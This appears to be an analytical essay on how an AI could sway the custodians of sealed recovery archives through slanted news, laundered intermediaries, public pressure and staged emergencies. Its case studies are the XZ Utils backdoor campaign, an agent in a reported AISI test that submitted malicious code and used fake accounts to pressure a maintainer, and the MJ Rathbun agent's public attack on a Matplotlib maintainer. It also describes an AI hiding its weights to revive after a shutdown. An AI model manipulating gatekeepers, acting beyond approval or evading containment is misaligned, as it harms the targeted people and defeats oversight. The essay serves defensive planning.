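# How an AI Could Influence the Custodians of a Sealed Archive Through Other People and False Information

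## Sealed archives, their custodians and the ban on contact

A sealed archive is an offline store of known-good software, hardware or records that stays closed until it is needed for a recovery. Its custodians are the people with authority to open it, change it, move it or refuse access to it. The archive could help a society rebuild its computing after a war, a solar storm or a very large cyberattack. Planning is harder if the cause of the disaster is still active, such as an uncontrolled AI system that people have confined or damaged but not destroyed. An obvious precaution in that case is a contact ban, which forbids custodians from communicating with an AI system, either directly or knowingly through a device.

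Even without contacting custodians, an AI could influence them through the news they read, the advice they take, the public they answer to and the emergencies they respond to, none of which the ban covers. The scenario is hypothetical, but parts of it are familiar to people who restore computers after criminal attacks.

### What an archive would hold, and why it stays offline

The nearest working model comes from advice on ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. The *#StopRansomware Guide*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and other bodies, recommends keeping "golden images", which are templates of an operating system and its applications for quickly rebuilding a machine. It also recommends keeping spare hardware, and storing source code or executable programs because some images will not install properly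 on different hardware. An archive meant to restart computing more widely would need more, such as the compilers that turn source code into running programs, and instructions on paper or film that someone can read before any computer works.

CISA advises keeping backups offline because many kinds of ransomware look for backups within reach and delete or encrypt them, so that the victim has to pay. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports a test of the same principle on AI agents that an attacker had compromised. Ordinary backups were enough to repair ordinary corruption. When the attack also destroyed the agent's backups, only storage outside the agent's authority survived, and the researchers used it to restore exact, working copies after all eight attacks they tried. Recovery depended on whether the compromised agent could reach the recovery copy.

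Isolated backups go out of date. Every successful restore in that experiment also erased the one legitimate change that the researchers had made since the backup, and an archive sealed for ten years would lack ten years of changes. CISA wants organisations to test their backups and update their golden images regularly, but each visit to a sealed store brings people and equipment close to the contents. It is also unknown how well such stores would perform against AI. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list restoring from air-gapped storage, which has no network connection, as a way to recover from AI-enabled cyberattacks, but warn that evidence on measures of this type is sparse.

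After an attack by a hostile AI, switching the old machines back on could revive it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, imagines an AI that splits up its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hides the pieces on many consumer devices. A small program monitors news articles and other communications for signs that people are relaxing their emergency measures, then reassembles the model. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher thinks it unlikely that anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

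Gruetzemacher's framework separates automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, from measures that people authorise deliberately and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is over. Circuit-breakers suit accidents, but they are generally a poor way to trigger the gravest step, shutting down power and production, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. Opening an archive does far less direct harm than such a shutdown, but it is also hard to undo, and an automatic trigger would have to rely on sensors or messages that an adversary could fake. Gruetzemacher allows automatic triggers with extreme thresholds when people have lost the ability to act. An archive's planners would face that problem too if most of the custodians died or disappeared.

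So people have to decide, and that makes them part of the security problem. The offline store closes the network path to the recovery copy, but the custodians are still a path to it.

### The GitHub Arctic Code Vault

One real store resembles part of this plan. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, took a snapshot of its active public projects on 2 February 2020 and had it written to film. That summer the film went to a disused coal mine on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard, and into a chamber deep in the permafrost (GitHub, 2020). GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* describes the finished vault two years later, with 188 reels in a 1,400-kilogram steel case and a "Tech Tree", a collection of mostly human-readable works that explain software, computers and the technologies beneath them. According to GitHub's *FAQ*, the chamber needs no electricity,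 several layers of physical access control protect it, and the public cannot access the code.

GitHub expects the vault's value to be mostly historical. GitHub's *Our Approach* also mentions futures in which working computers have outlasted their software, and needs that nobody can foresee, like the one that prompted the search for the old Saturn V rocket blueprints after the Challenger disaster. None of its scenarios involves an adversary trying to corrupt the archive or mislead its keepers.

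The contents reflect that purpose. The snapshot may leave out large binary files, and the stored code keeps every bug it had in February 2020. GitHub also made a companion set of 17,000 projects, which, according to its *Preserving open source software for future generations*, is meant for libraries in Oxford, Alexandria and Stanford. An algorithm chose those projects by their popularity and by how much other software depends on them, without GitHub judging their quality. This is a sensible way to build a library for historians. A team rebuilding after an attack would also need someone to have checked that the software was sound, and a release condition, which is a test written in advance that events must meet before the archive opens.

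### What an attacker could gain, and two kinds of error

An AI that was trying to prevent a recovery, or to survive one, could benefit from several different outcomes. Early opening would bring the clean copies out while compromised machines were still running, and the AI could then study or corrupt them. Altered contents might be worse, since the rebuilders would install the attacker's changes themselves. Knowledge of the location would make theft or sabotage easier. (GitHub publishes the location of its vault, which is reasonable given what the vault is for.)

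The AI might also benefit if the archive stayed shut when people needed it, or if they were afraid to use it. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (Chiu, 2026) draws on 797 records and other sources about ransomware to identify nine ways a factory's recovery can fail. One is a restore point that nobody can vouch for, because responders may not know when the intruder first got in or whether the intruder reached the backups before the encryption began. Chiu proposes a file of evidence that outsiders can audit, showing where the copy came from and how people checked it. Without such a file, a rumour of tampering could stop people from using an archive as effectively as real tampering.

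Custodians can therefore make two mistakes. They can open the archive when the release condition has not actually been met (wrongful release), or keep it closed when people need it (wrongful refusal). Precautions against one tend to make the other more likely. A compulsory month of waiting, for example, gives investigators time to expose a hoax, but if the disaster is real, it leaves hospitals without working computers for another month. The attacker can push towards either mistake, and custodians who have trained only to resist demands to open the archive will be poorly prepared for an attacker who wants it to stay shut.

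### An invented archive with five custodians

Suppose an archive has five custodians in different cities, and three of them must agree before it opens, a rule called threshold approval. The release condition is that ordinary backups have failed to restore computing across the region and that the hostile AI no longer controls the machines at the place where rebuilding would start. All five custodians are under a contact ban. Custodians of real keys and stores follow more elaborate procedures, but this example is enough to show the problem.

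If *k* of *n* custodians must approve a release, a wrongful release takes *k* mistaken approvals, and the archive stays shut if *n* − *k* + 1 custodians refuse or cannot be reached. When three of five must approve, both numbers are three. If the threshold is raised to four, a wrongful release takes four mistakes, but a necessary release can be blocked by any two custodians who have doubts, are ill or are cut off.

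The contact ban comes from proposals to confine an AI and limit who speaks with it. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examined ways to control an "Oracle", an AI that acts only by answering questions. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) called for policies on whom an AI may communicate with and through what media, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) added that messages from the AI might reach untrained staff. These proposals all put the barrier around the AI, but in the invented archive it surrounds five people, and the AI may still have much of the outside world to work with.

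A confined AI might not need to persuade its keepers in conversation. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) mentions blackmail and bribery, as well as answers that subtly change the world in ways that eventually lead to the AI's release. Four indirect routes matter most for the five custodians.

The first method is to shape the news that custodians receive. A custodian's information environment is all the sources from which that person learns about the outside world. False or slanted reports in those sources could make a ruined region appear to be recovering, or the reverse. A custodian who reads such a report in a newspaper has not broken the ban, because the ban covers only contact that the custodian knows about.

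Influence can also reach a custodian through intermediaries, people or organisations that pass it on knowingly or not. Suppose an engineer whom one custodian has trusted for years says the seals are failing and advises moving the contents. The engineer heard this from a consultant, who was working for a client nobody has met. The engineer is being honest, and the consultant may be too. This is laundered influence, whose origin stays hidden because it arrives through people who seem independent.

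Public pressure can work without changing what a custodian believes. Petitions, hostile articles and calls for resignation can make refusal so unpleasant that a custodian gives in or leaves, and a successor may be easier to influence. Some of the critics may be sock puppets, false identities that make one actor look like several people. Others may be frightened citizens with good reason to want their computers back, and the custodians may have no quick way to tell them apart.

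The last route is a false emergency, a staged or invented event that seems to demand a decision within the hour. It mainly cuts short the time for checking. A report of fire at the store might persuade three custodians to approve an opening they would have refused after a day's thought, or lead them to move the contents and so reveal where the archive is.

An attacker could combine the routes. A false news report of an emergency can cause real public anger, which honest officials then pass on to the custodians. Such a report would be a common cause, a single event or source that misleads several custodians at once, so requiring three approvals may give little more protection than requiring one.

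Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, are more hopeful about the human side. Writing about their work at RAND, an American research organisation, they treat people as "side channels" through which an AI might get around technical security. They hypothesise that persuasion might fail and might expose the AI, and that requiring several people to authorise an action makes such an attack harder still. This is plausible if the AI has to bribe or win over three people separately, because any one of them might report it. It is less convincing if all five custodians read the same false report on the same morning, because the AI has not approached any of them and they may have nothing to report.

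### What similar cases can and cannot show

None of the sources used describes an AI or people attacking the custodians of an archive in this way. Such attacks may still have happened, since custodians have reasons to keep quiet about attempts, and influence that went undetected would leave no record.

The evidence therefore has to come from people in comparable positions: software maintainers who decide which changes enter a program, editors who decide what to publish, and railway controllers who decide whether trains run. A recorded case can show that a particular route of influence worked on someone with real authority. It may also show how long the deception took and which check exposed it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar limit in disaster planning, where local incidents can help to assess particular mechanisms, but applying them to a disruption of civilisation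 requires assumptions about which resources survive, which dependencies people share and whether restoration is feasible.

The jobs differ in ways that affect the comparison. A maintainer may work alone, so that one tired person is the only defence, whereas three people would have to fail at the invented archive. Editors routinely deal with strangers and can print a correction afterwards. A controller who hears that a bridge may be damaged is right to stop the trains before checking, because a delay does much less harm than a derailment. The archive's custodians have no safe default, since opening and refusing can both be disastrous. A railway hoax therefore shows that a false report can trigger an urgent decision, but gives little indication of whether the custodians would open the archive on similar evidence.

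Recorded cases also cannot be used to estimate a success rate. They include only attempts that someone discovered, so they probably omit the most skilful ones, along with many failures too dull to write up. The first omission makes the estimate too low and the second makes it too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

A case's relevance to the archive scenario also depends on who was acting. If people deceived a maintainer without any AI, the case shows a human weakness but not whether an AI would find and exploit it unaided. If people used an AI as a tool, the case is evidence of what the tool can produce, but the people chose the aim. A case in which an AI pressured someone on its own initiative would be closer to the archive scenario, but if the target did not give in, it would show only that an AI can make the attempt.

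## XZ Utils: invented users press a maintainer to share control

XZ Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files. Most Linux systems include it because they use it to package software and because other programs rely on its code library. Lasse Collin designed its file format, with some help, between 2005 and 2008. For years afterwards he maintained the code alone, unpaid and in his spare time.

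That made him a custodian, though nobody had appointed him. Collin chose which changes went into XZ Utils and who else could make them. The groups that assemble Linux into complete systems, called distributions, passed his releases on to their users. In the notation of the invented archive, *n* and *k* were both one. Between 2021 and 2024, somebody obtained a share of his authority by offering help under one name while complaints about his slowness arrived under other names. They then used that authority to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. There is no evidence that an AI took part.

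### Help from one side, complaints from the other

The helper used the name Jia Tan. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) traces the campaign to 29 October 2021, when Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a patch, or proposed change, that added a small settings file for text editors. More patches followed, which Cox considers fine even in retrospect. Jia Tan also built a record elsewhere, writing more than 500 patches for several projects, according to Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*.

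In late April 2022, someone using the name "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was stuck. Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches by then. On 19 May, "Dennis Ens" politely asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised the same day, writing that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role.

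Kumar then criticized Collin directly, writing on 7 June that nothing would progress without a new maintainer and that the current one had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues, among other things, had limited what he could do. He added that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Six days later, Kumar accused him of choking the project. On 21 June, Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health, advised him to know his limits, said that "the community desires more" and asked why he did not hand over one of the two versions. The next day, Kumar publicly asked Jia Tan why Jia could not commit the stuck patch. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

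By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan was adding changes to the code directly. In January 2023, Collin built his last release before the attack, and Jia Tan built the next one in March.

### Why refusing looked irresponsible

The complaints and the offer of help together made refusal look selfish, because a capable volunteer was available while users' needs went unmet. If Collin had received only complaints, he would have felt that he had failed but had nobody to take over the work, and he could have put off an offer of help for another year if no one had been complaining.

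The complaints were also partly true, and Collin admitted that patches waited a long time. A maintainer who dismissed every such message would fail real users.

It is less certain that the pressure caused the handover. Cox thinks it did, but Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages, and he needed help regardless of the messages. Kumar and Ens may only have hurried a decision he would have made anyway. Collin could probably settle this. In *xz backdoor* (2024), a page he keeps under his username, Larhzu, he promises an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, but he had not finished it when he updated the page in January 2025.

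In the nastiest message of the series, sent on 21 June, Ens used Collin's ill health, which Collin had disclosed thirteen days earlier, as a reason for him to give up control. A co-maintainer might have asked who Ens was, but Collin had none, and the person closest to that role was Jia Tan.

The attack is not a reason for custodians to hide their illnesses. A reader commenting on *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, pointed out that a maintainer who has to keep such problems secret can be blackmailed. The malicious code might then have arrived under Collin's own trusted name. According to the article itself, exhaustion probably doesn't explain everything, since paid and unstressed maintainers also welcome help from strangers, and an attacker willing to spend years has a good chance of earning trust in many projects.

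### Nobody else had to agree

No committee or second maintainer reviewed the handover. Collin could appoint a colleague on his own, just as he could accept a patch.

The appointment raised *n* to two but left *k* at one, since either maintainer could publish a release alone. Releases could continue if one maintainer fell ill, but a single hostile maintainer could still publish a bad release, and there were now two people who might be hostile.

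Jia Tan then took control of the places where a warning might arrive. In March 2023 Jia Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, Google's automatic bug-finding service, to receive its reports on XZ. According to LWN, Jia Tan also rewrote the project's security policy to try to contain the disclosure of any flaws. In January 2024 the project's web page moved to a service where Jia Tan could control it. Collin, who had kept sole access to his own older website, moved the project back there after the attack.

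Jia Tan added the hidden code on 23 February 2024 and released it the next day. The backdoor altered a library that several distributions load along with OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to machines remotely. It would have let the attacker run any command on such a machine without logging in. Reviewers had little chance of spotting it, because Jia Tan had disguised most of it as test data, and the script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public code.

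The release could do little damage until distributions adopted it, so the campaign moved on to a second set of custodians. Jia Tan emailed a developer who could update Fedora, one of the larger distributions. On 25 March, a "Hans Jansen" asked Debian, another large distribution, for the newest version of XZ, and two more unknown accounts backed the request the next day. They could point to a real fault, because the backdoor had been causing errors in Valgrind, a tool for finding memory problems. The newest version contained a repaired backdoor that was meant to stop the errors.

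A Debian contributor objected to outsiders making such a large update and asked whether the package's usual maintainer was still active. One of the accounts replied that fixing the fault should come before a policy debate. Debian accepted the new version on 27 March. This was a small false emergency, since the attacker had caused the fault and was offering the new version as the fix.

### An outsider notices slow logins

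Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, discovered the attack by accident. Over several weeks he had noticed that remote logins on Debian machines were using too much processor time, and he had seen the Valgrind errors. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a rejected login took about 0.8 seconds with the altered library and 0.3 seconds without it. He first suspected Debian's own package, then found the fault in XZ's official releases.

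Freund did not report the backdoor to the project because somebody inside it seemed to be involved. He told Debian and a private security list for distributions, and published his findings on 29 March. Most of the distributions that had picked up the affected versions had put them only in pre-release systems. LWN attributes the discovery to a great deal of luck and to a community with the skill and access to investigate when a machine behaves strangely.

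Freund sent his warning outside the project's own channels, some of which now led to the attacker. The warning also depended on somebody running the software and paying attention to it, and nobody measures login times in a sealed store. Debian's development version contained a backdoored release from 26 February to 28 March. An archivist who took a snapshot of it during that period would have sealed the backdoor in as known-good software, and a custodian who then guarded the store perfectly for ten years would have preserved the backdoor.

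### One actor or several

Jia Tan's identity was still unknown when FOSS Force published *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* in July 2026. The accounts' messages and their dates are on record, but it is an inference, though a strong one, that one person or group ran all the accounts.

Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* reports that complainers who used Proton Mail had encryption keys created on the day of their first post or a few days before. This may mean the accounts were new, though a user can also make new keys for an old account. Securelist noticed similar misspellings in the messages of Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens. On a Debian mailing list, Lucas (2024) called Kumar a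 likely fake person and wondered whether Ens was another.

Impatient users are common in free software, however. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that the pattern looked like a network of sock puppets but could still be coincidence. Securelist leaves three possibilities open: a small team ran the whole campaign, one person played every part, or Jia Tan was a genuine contributor whom a team manipulated in early 2024. In the third case, Kumar and Ens may simply have been annoyed users.

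That last version would help explain why Jia Tan made the malicious changes at unusual hours. It does not fit well with the behavior of Hans Jansen, who supplied code in June 2023 that the backdoor later relied on, disappeared, and returned nine months later to press Debian to adopt the backdoored release. Cox allows that the 2023 code could have been an innocent improvement, but Jansen's return is hard to explain innocently. A single operator or a coordinated group is more likely. Whether a government was behind it is speculation, though LWN does not find the idea far-fetched.

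### The approach to the OpenJS Foundation

About two weeks after Freund's disclosure, Ginn and Arasaratnam's *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* described a similar attempt on the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. Its council had received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders urged OpenJS to update a popular project to fix critical vulnerabilities, but did not identify any. They also asked for the role of maintainer, although they had done little for the project.

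OpenJS gave none of them access. Its team also recognised the pattern in two projects that it does not host, and alerted CISA.

Ginn and Arasaratnam point out that the project already had security policies. It probably also helped that the emails reached a council, whose members could compare them, rather than one tired volunteer. But the attempt was much cruder than the one on XZ. Bachmeyer (2024), replying on the mailing list where Freund had published his findings, noted that Jia Tan had contributed patches for some time before seeking the role, whereas these senders wanted access up front. Bachmeyer suspected ordinary criminals who had read about the technique and lacked the patience for it. The failure is therefore good evidence that a group with rules can turn away strangers who have no record, but weak evidence that the same group would have turned away Jia Tan, who had months of useful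 work to point to by the summer of 2022.

### What changed afterwards

Ginn and Arasaratnam advised projects to have a second developer review changes before accepting them, even when they come from a maintainer. They also recommended limiting who can publish releases and periodically checking whether anyone has met the people with access. They added that maintainers should notice when an exchange leaves them doubting themselves or feeling that they are not doing enough. Collin's exchanges in June 2022 fit this description. They conceded that their technical recommendations will not stop a persistent attacker of this type. Many projects also have no second developer to review changes.

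Arch Linux began building XZ from its public code on 28 March 2024, and the Haiku operating system made a similar switch two days later. Their users then received packages built from code that anyone could inspect. Collin published notes from his review of the code and issued clean releases on 29 May. In January 2025 he opened an account for donations, which may ease a lone maintainer's workload but do not provide a second person to check his decisions.

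### Would a ban on contact with AI have helped?

If Collin had been under a contact ban in 2022, he would have seen no reason to apply it, because the messages seemed to come from people, and probably did, and dealt with ordinary project business. He knew the senders only by their names, email addresses and code, which would have looked the same to him if an AI had produced them all.

A stricter rule could be to treat every stranger as a possible machine until someone trustworthy has met them. This would have forced whoever was behind Jia Tan to appear in person or find someone who would. It would also have excluded many honest contributors, and LWN considers it one of free software's strengths that projects can give responsibility to people nobody has met. An archive's custodians can be more suspicious because they do not need a steady supply of work from strangers.

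The custodians do need successors, though, and the XZ campaign attacked a maintainer's choice of colleague. Kumar and Ens asked Collin to let someone else share the work, which was reasonable advice for a man in his position. They never asked him to publish anything harmful. A patient attacker could approach the five-custodian archive the same way, by getting one dependable newcomer appointed, who could then recommend the next.

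An AI has since tried something similar on its own initiative. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. This happened during a cybersecurity test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, which later confirmed the incident (AISI, 2026). The testers had given the model internet access and switched off some safeguards, but they had not approved any action against outsiders. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs, and this was the most serious.

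The attempt failed because a student noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer, who closed the request. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the student did not realise that an AI was behind both accounts arguing with him. A contact ban would therefore not have made him stop reading. Seeing the two accounts agree made him doubt his own judgement, and he settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment to see what it did.

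## Matplotlib: an AI agent attacks a maintainer in public

Five months before that test, another AI agent put pressure on a software maintainer, but it did not pretend to be human. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he rejected a contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun, and an article attacking his character appeared on the agent's blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts under that title, Shambaugh (2026) described himself as the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper".

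The maintainer was certainly a gatekeeper, but whether the operation was autonomous is less certain. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave AI agents working on their own computers with little supervision, and for the first six days nobody admitted to setting this one up.

### From a closed request to a public article

On 10 February the agent opened a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. The change would have replaced one function with a faster equivalent in a few places. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* gives a speed-up of up to 36%, a figure the agent took from the project's description of the task. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was for human contributors. The maintainers had labelled it a "good first issue", meaning an easy job that helps a newcomer learn how the project works. Shambaugh later explained that he had found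 the improvement and run the measurements himself, and that writing them up had taken him longer than making the change would have.

*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), also on the agent's blog, records what came next. The agent searched Shambaugh's GitHub history and found at least seven performance improvements of his that the project had accepted. It accused him of hypocrisy because his 25% speed-up had been accepted and the agent's 36% one (by Shambaugh's measurement) had not. In an article of about 1,100 words, it attributed the refusal to insecurity and prejudice, used personal information from elsewhere on the internet, and included details that Shambaugh says were invented. The agent then posted a link to the article under the closed request, with a comment that his prejudice was hurting Matplotlib.

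After the refusal, the agent could no longer get the code in by the normal route, though it could have asked for an explanation, as Shambaugh later told it. Instead, it appealed to the public, who had no say over the code but could affect Shambaugh's reputation. The complaints about XZ Utils had mostly stayed on the project's mailing list, but this article was on the open web, where a future employer might find it. The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh backed down and perhaps to appeal to the other maintainers.

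The agent's complaint was partly fair, because Shambaugh had closed the request without reviewing the code. One reader told him that he could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the code on technical grounds. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code anyway. But much of the purpose of a rule about who may contribute is to save volunteers from studying every submission. The drawback is that outsiders can easily mistake such a rule for prejudice, and they can follow a story about prejudice much more easily than a technical argument about array functions.

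### How much the agent did by itself

Shambaugh asked his readers for help analysing the account's activity, and one of them, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract it from GitHub. Shambaugh's record shows the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared 8 hours into this stretch. This is good evidence that software was running the account, since few people could keep up that pace. It is weaker evidence about who chose the attack, because a person could have sent the agent an instruction at any point without leaving a trace on GitHub.

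Six days after the article appeared, the operator came forward anonymously with a statement, which Shambaugh reproduces. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, blog often about its work, and set its own reminders to check for replies. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared, and recalled saying afterwards only that the agent should act more professionally. In one line of the statement, the operator says that they *did* tell the agent what to say, but in context this is almost certainly a slip for "did not".

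The setup made the agent hard to trace. The operator switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. GitHub holds the owner of an automated account responsible for what the account does. But as The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) noted, GitHub did not specify whether the owner has to answer inquiries.

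OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a plain text file called SOUL.md, which the agent can edit. The operator's copy describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to stand down when it is right, to champion free speech, and "Don't be an asshole." Nothing in it calls for attacks on anyone, and Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added. The agent may have added them itself, perhaps after spending time early on in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A matching copy of the file, without its last few lines, appeared in a post on the agent's blog, and Shambaugh treats the match as evidence for the operator's story. But the operator could also post to that blog, so the second copy is not independent confirmation.

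Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's instruction or approval. He gives the other 25% to a person having chosen or approved the attack, with 20% for the operator and 5% for a human posing as an AI. In support of the last possibility, he notes that no attack like this had happened before, and that a Tsinghua University study attributed an estimated 54% of the activity on Moltbook to people posing as bots. Against it, he cites the speed of the research, the factual errors, and a prose style quite unlike the operator's, including the shape of the apostrophes. These are one man's estimates, and he was the target, but he sets out the evidence against his own view in some detail.

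Others were more doubtful, at least before the operator appeared. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but its owner could just as easily have told it to. 404 Media, in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, saw no way to tell which had happened from the information online. The Internet Governance Project, in *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026), argued that apparent autonomy tends to vanish once the instructions behind it become public. It listed questions to answer first, including who created the accounts and whether a person had prompted the agent to submit code or write posts.

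The operator's statement answers several of these questions and partly supports the sceptics. A person gave the agent its aim, its blog and a standing order to deal with replies. The agent probably decided for itself to use the blog against Shambaugh. That is less independence than the word "autonomous" suggests, but it matters to a custodian because an operator who didn't want to attack anyone may still have set off an attack.

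People can also use this uncertainty to hide their own role. RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026) quotes DFRLab researcher Esteban Ponce de León about Moltbook. He warns of a "deniability shield", in which someone instructs an agent and readers take the result for the machine's own behaviour. The person's influence is laundered through the AI. Investigators who trace an attack on a custodian to an AI account would therefore still have to look for a person behind it.

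### Ars Technica adds false quotations

On Friday 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the affair without contacting Shambaugh. It attributed quotations to his blog that he had not written, including a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

Shambaugh's blog blocks AI tools from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotations when it could not open the page. The reporter, Benj Edwards, gave a different explanation, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026). He said he was working in bed with COVID and a fever when he tried to extract exact quotations from the post with an experimental AI tool. The tool failed on content-policy grounds because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended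 up with a paraphrase, which he mistook for Shambaugh's own words and did not check against the original.

The site took the article down the same day. Two days later, Ars Technica acknowledged in its *Editor’s Note* (2026) that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations and called their publication a serious failure of its standards. By the end of the month Edwards had lost his job, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

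Ars Technica was an honest intermediary. MJ Rathbun had not recruited it, and the false quotations did not help the agent's case. They were sensible and Shambaugh might well have said them, so an editor had little reason to query them. A reporter covering a dispute about the five-custodian archive could make the same mistake and attribute to one custodian a plausible but false statement about when the archive would open. The other four might then act on it. An attacker would only need to start a dispute that reporters wanted to cover quickly, without planting the false statement.

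Shambaugh could expose the error because he was following the coverage and knew what he had written. The correction then caused some confusion too. A notice on the withdrawn article said only that the story had not met the site's standards. Shambaugh asked for the specific reason because readers might conclude that the attack had never happened as described, and he wrote that some already had. Second-hand coverage misled people even without invented quotations. The Internet Governance Project had read about the case in the *Wall Street Journal* and asked whether a laboratory had staged it and what connected Shambaugh to the AI company Anthropic, although his own account had been online for three days.

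### Why the pressure failed

The article persuaded many strangers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog instead of to his post or the full discussion. This is a rough figure based on the comments he happened to read, but it suggests that people's reactions depended heavily on which version they saw first.

The maintainers did not change their decision. Closing the request had been routine because they already had a policy that a human must understand and answer for any new code. A copy of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* from November 2025 restricts the use of generative AI, and by June 2026 Matplotlib explicitly barred bots and agents from interacting with the project directly, which is close to a contact ban. Any maintainer who followed the policy would have closed the request, so the agent's theory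 about Shambaugh's ego was irrelevant.

Shambaugh also had colleagues, unlike Lasse Collin of XZ Utils. Under the closed request, Jody Klymak remarked drily that AI agents were now "doing personal takedowns", and Tim Hoffmann urged the agent to behave and to try to understand the project's policy. In a long, polite reply, Shambaugh called the article wholly inappropriate but did not ban the agent. The agent published an apology within about a day.

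Shambaugh considers himself an unusually well-prepared target. He had experimented with AI agents on his own machine, so he recognised that one had written the article and did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He had already removed his personal details from online data brokers and frozen his credit reports. He also had several free hours that day to write his own account, which he hoped would become established before the agent's did.

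It was a fairly easy test, though, because the agent made one attack and then apologised, the code was of little value, and Shambaugh had no damaging secret for it to find. He believes the same kind of attack would already work against the right person. The case also doesn't show which of his advantages mattered most, and he might have stood firm with only the policy to support him.

A custodian in hiding could still follow the policy, since applying a release condition does not require a telephone or a friendly colleague. Support from colleagues is harder to arrange. If the five custodians are not allowed to talk to each other, one could face an attack alone while the other four read the accusations and wonder whether they are true.

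Shambaugh learned much of what he knows about AI by using it. A strict ban on contact with AI would deny custodians that experience, so they would have to learn from other people what an agent's attack looks like.

The quick public reply would be the hardest to keep. A secret custodian cannot answer an article without confirming that it names the right person, and an isolated one may not hear of it until the officials who oversee the archive have already read it. A spokesperson with a fast and trustworthy way to learn the facts could reply instead. Secrecy would make the attack harder to begin, because MJ Rathbun built its case from years of public work under Shambaugh's real name. But once somebody leaked the custodian's name, secrecy would mainly keep the custodian from answering.

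## Bogus Bylines and Dark Clark: planted articles and an unwitting research centre

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups that put their material into other people's publications under false names. They did so deliberately, whereas Ars Technica printed its false quotations by accident. Bogus Bylines, which originated in Iran, invented journalists and got real outlets to publish their articles. Dark Clark, which originated in Russia, ran a research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. People directed both operations and used AI as a tool.

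### How Ervin Hoskins reached a Florida weekly

The Iranian group wrote its prompts in Persian. According to Infobae's *Una campaña iraní publicó artículos falsos en medios estadounidenses reales utilizando ChatGPT* (2026), a Spanish translation of a Washington Post article, the operators first produced an article in English, then asked ChatGPT to adapt it to one outlet's submission rules and write the email pitching it to an editor. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes the chatbot as refining the articles, so it is unclear how much of the writing the operators did themselves.

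They used seven invented authors. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that almost 100 articles under these names appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, and that the pace picked up after war broke out between the United States and Iran. Most reports give OpenAI's count of about a dozen outlets, but Infobae reports at least 20.

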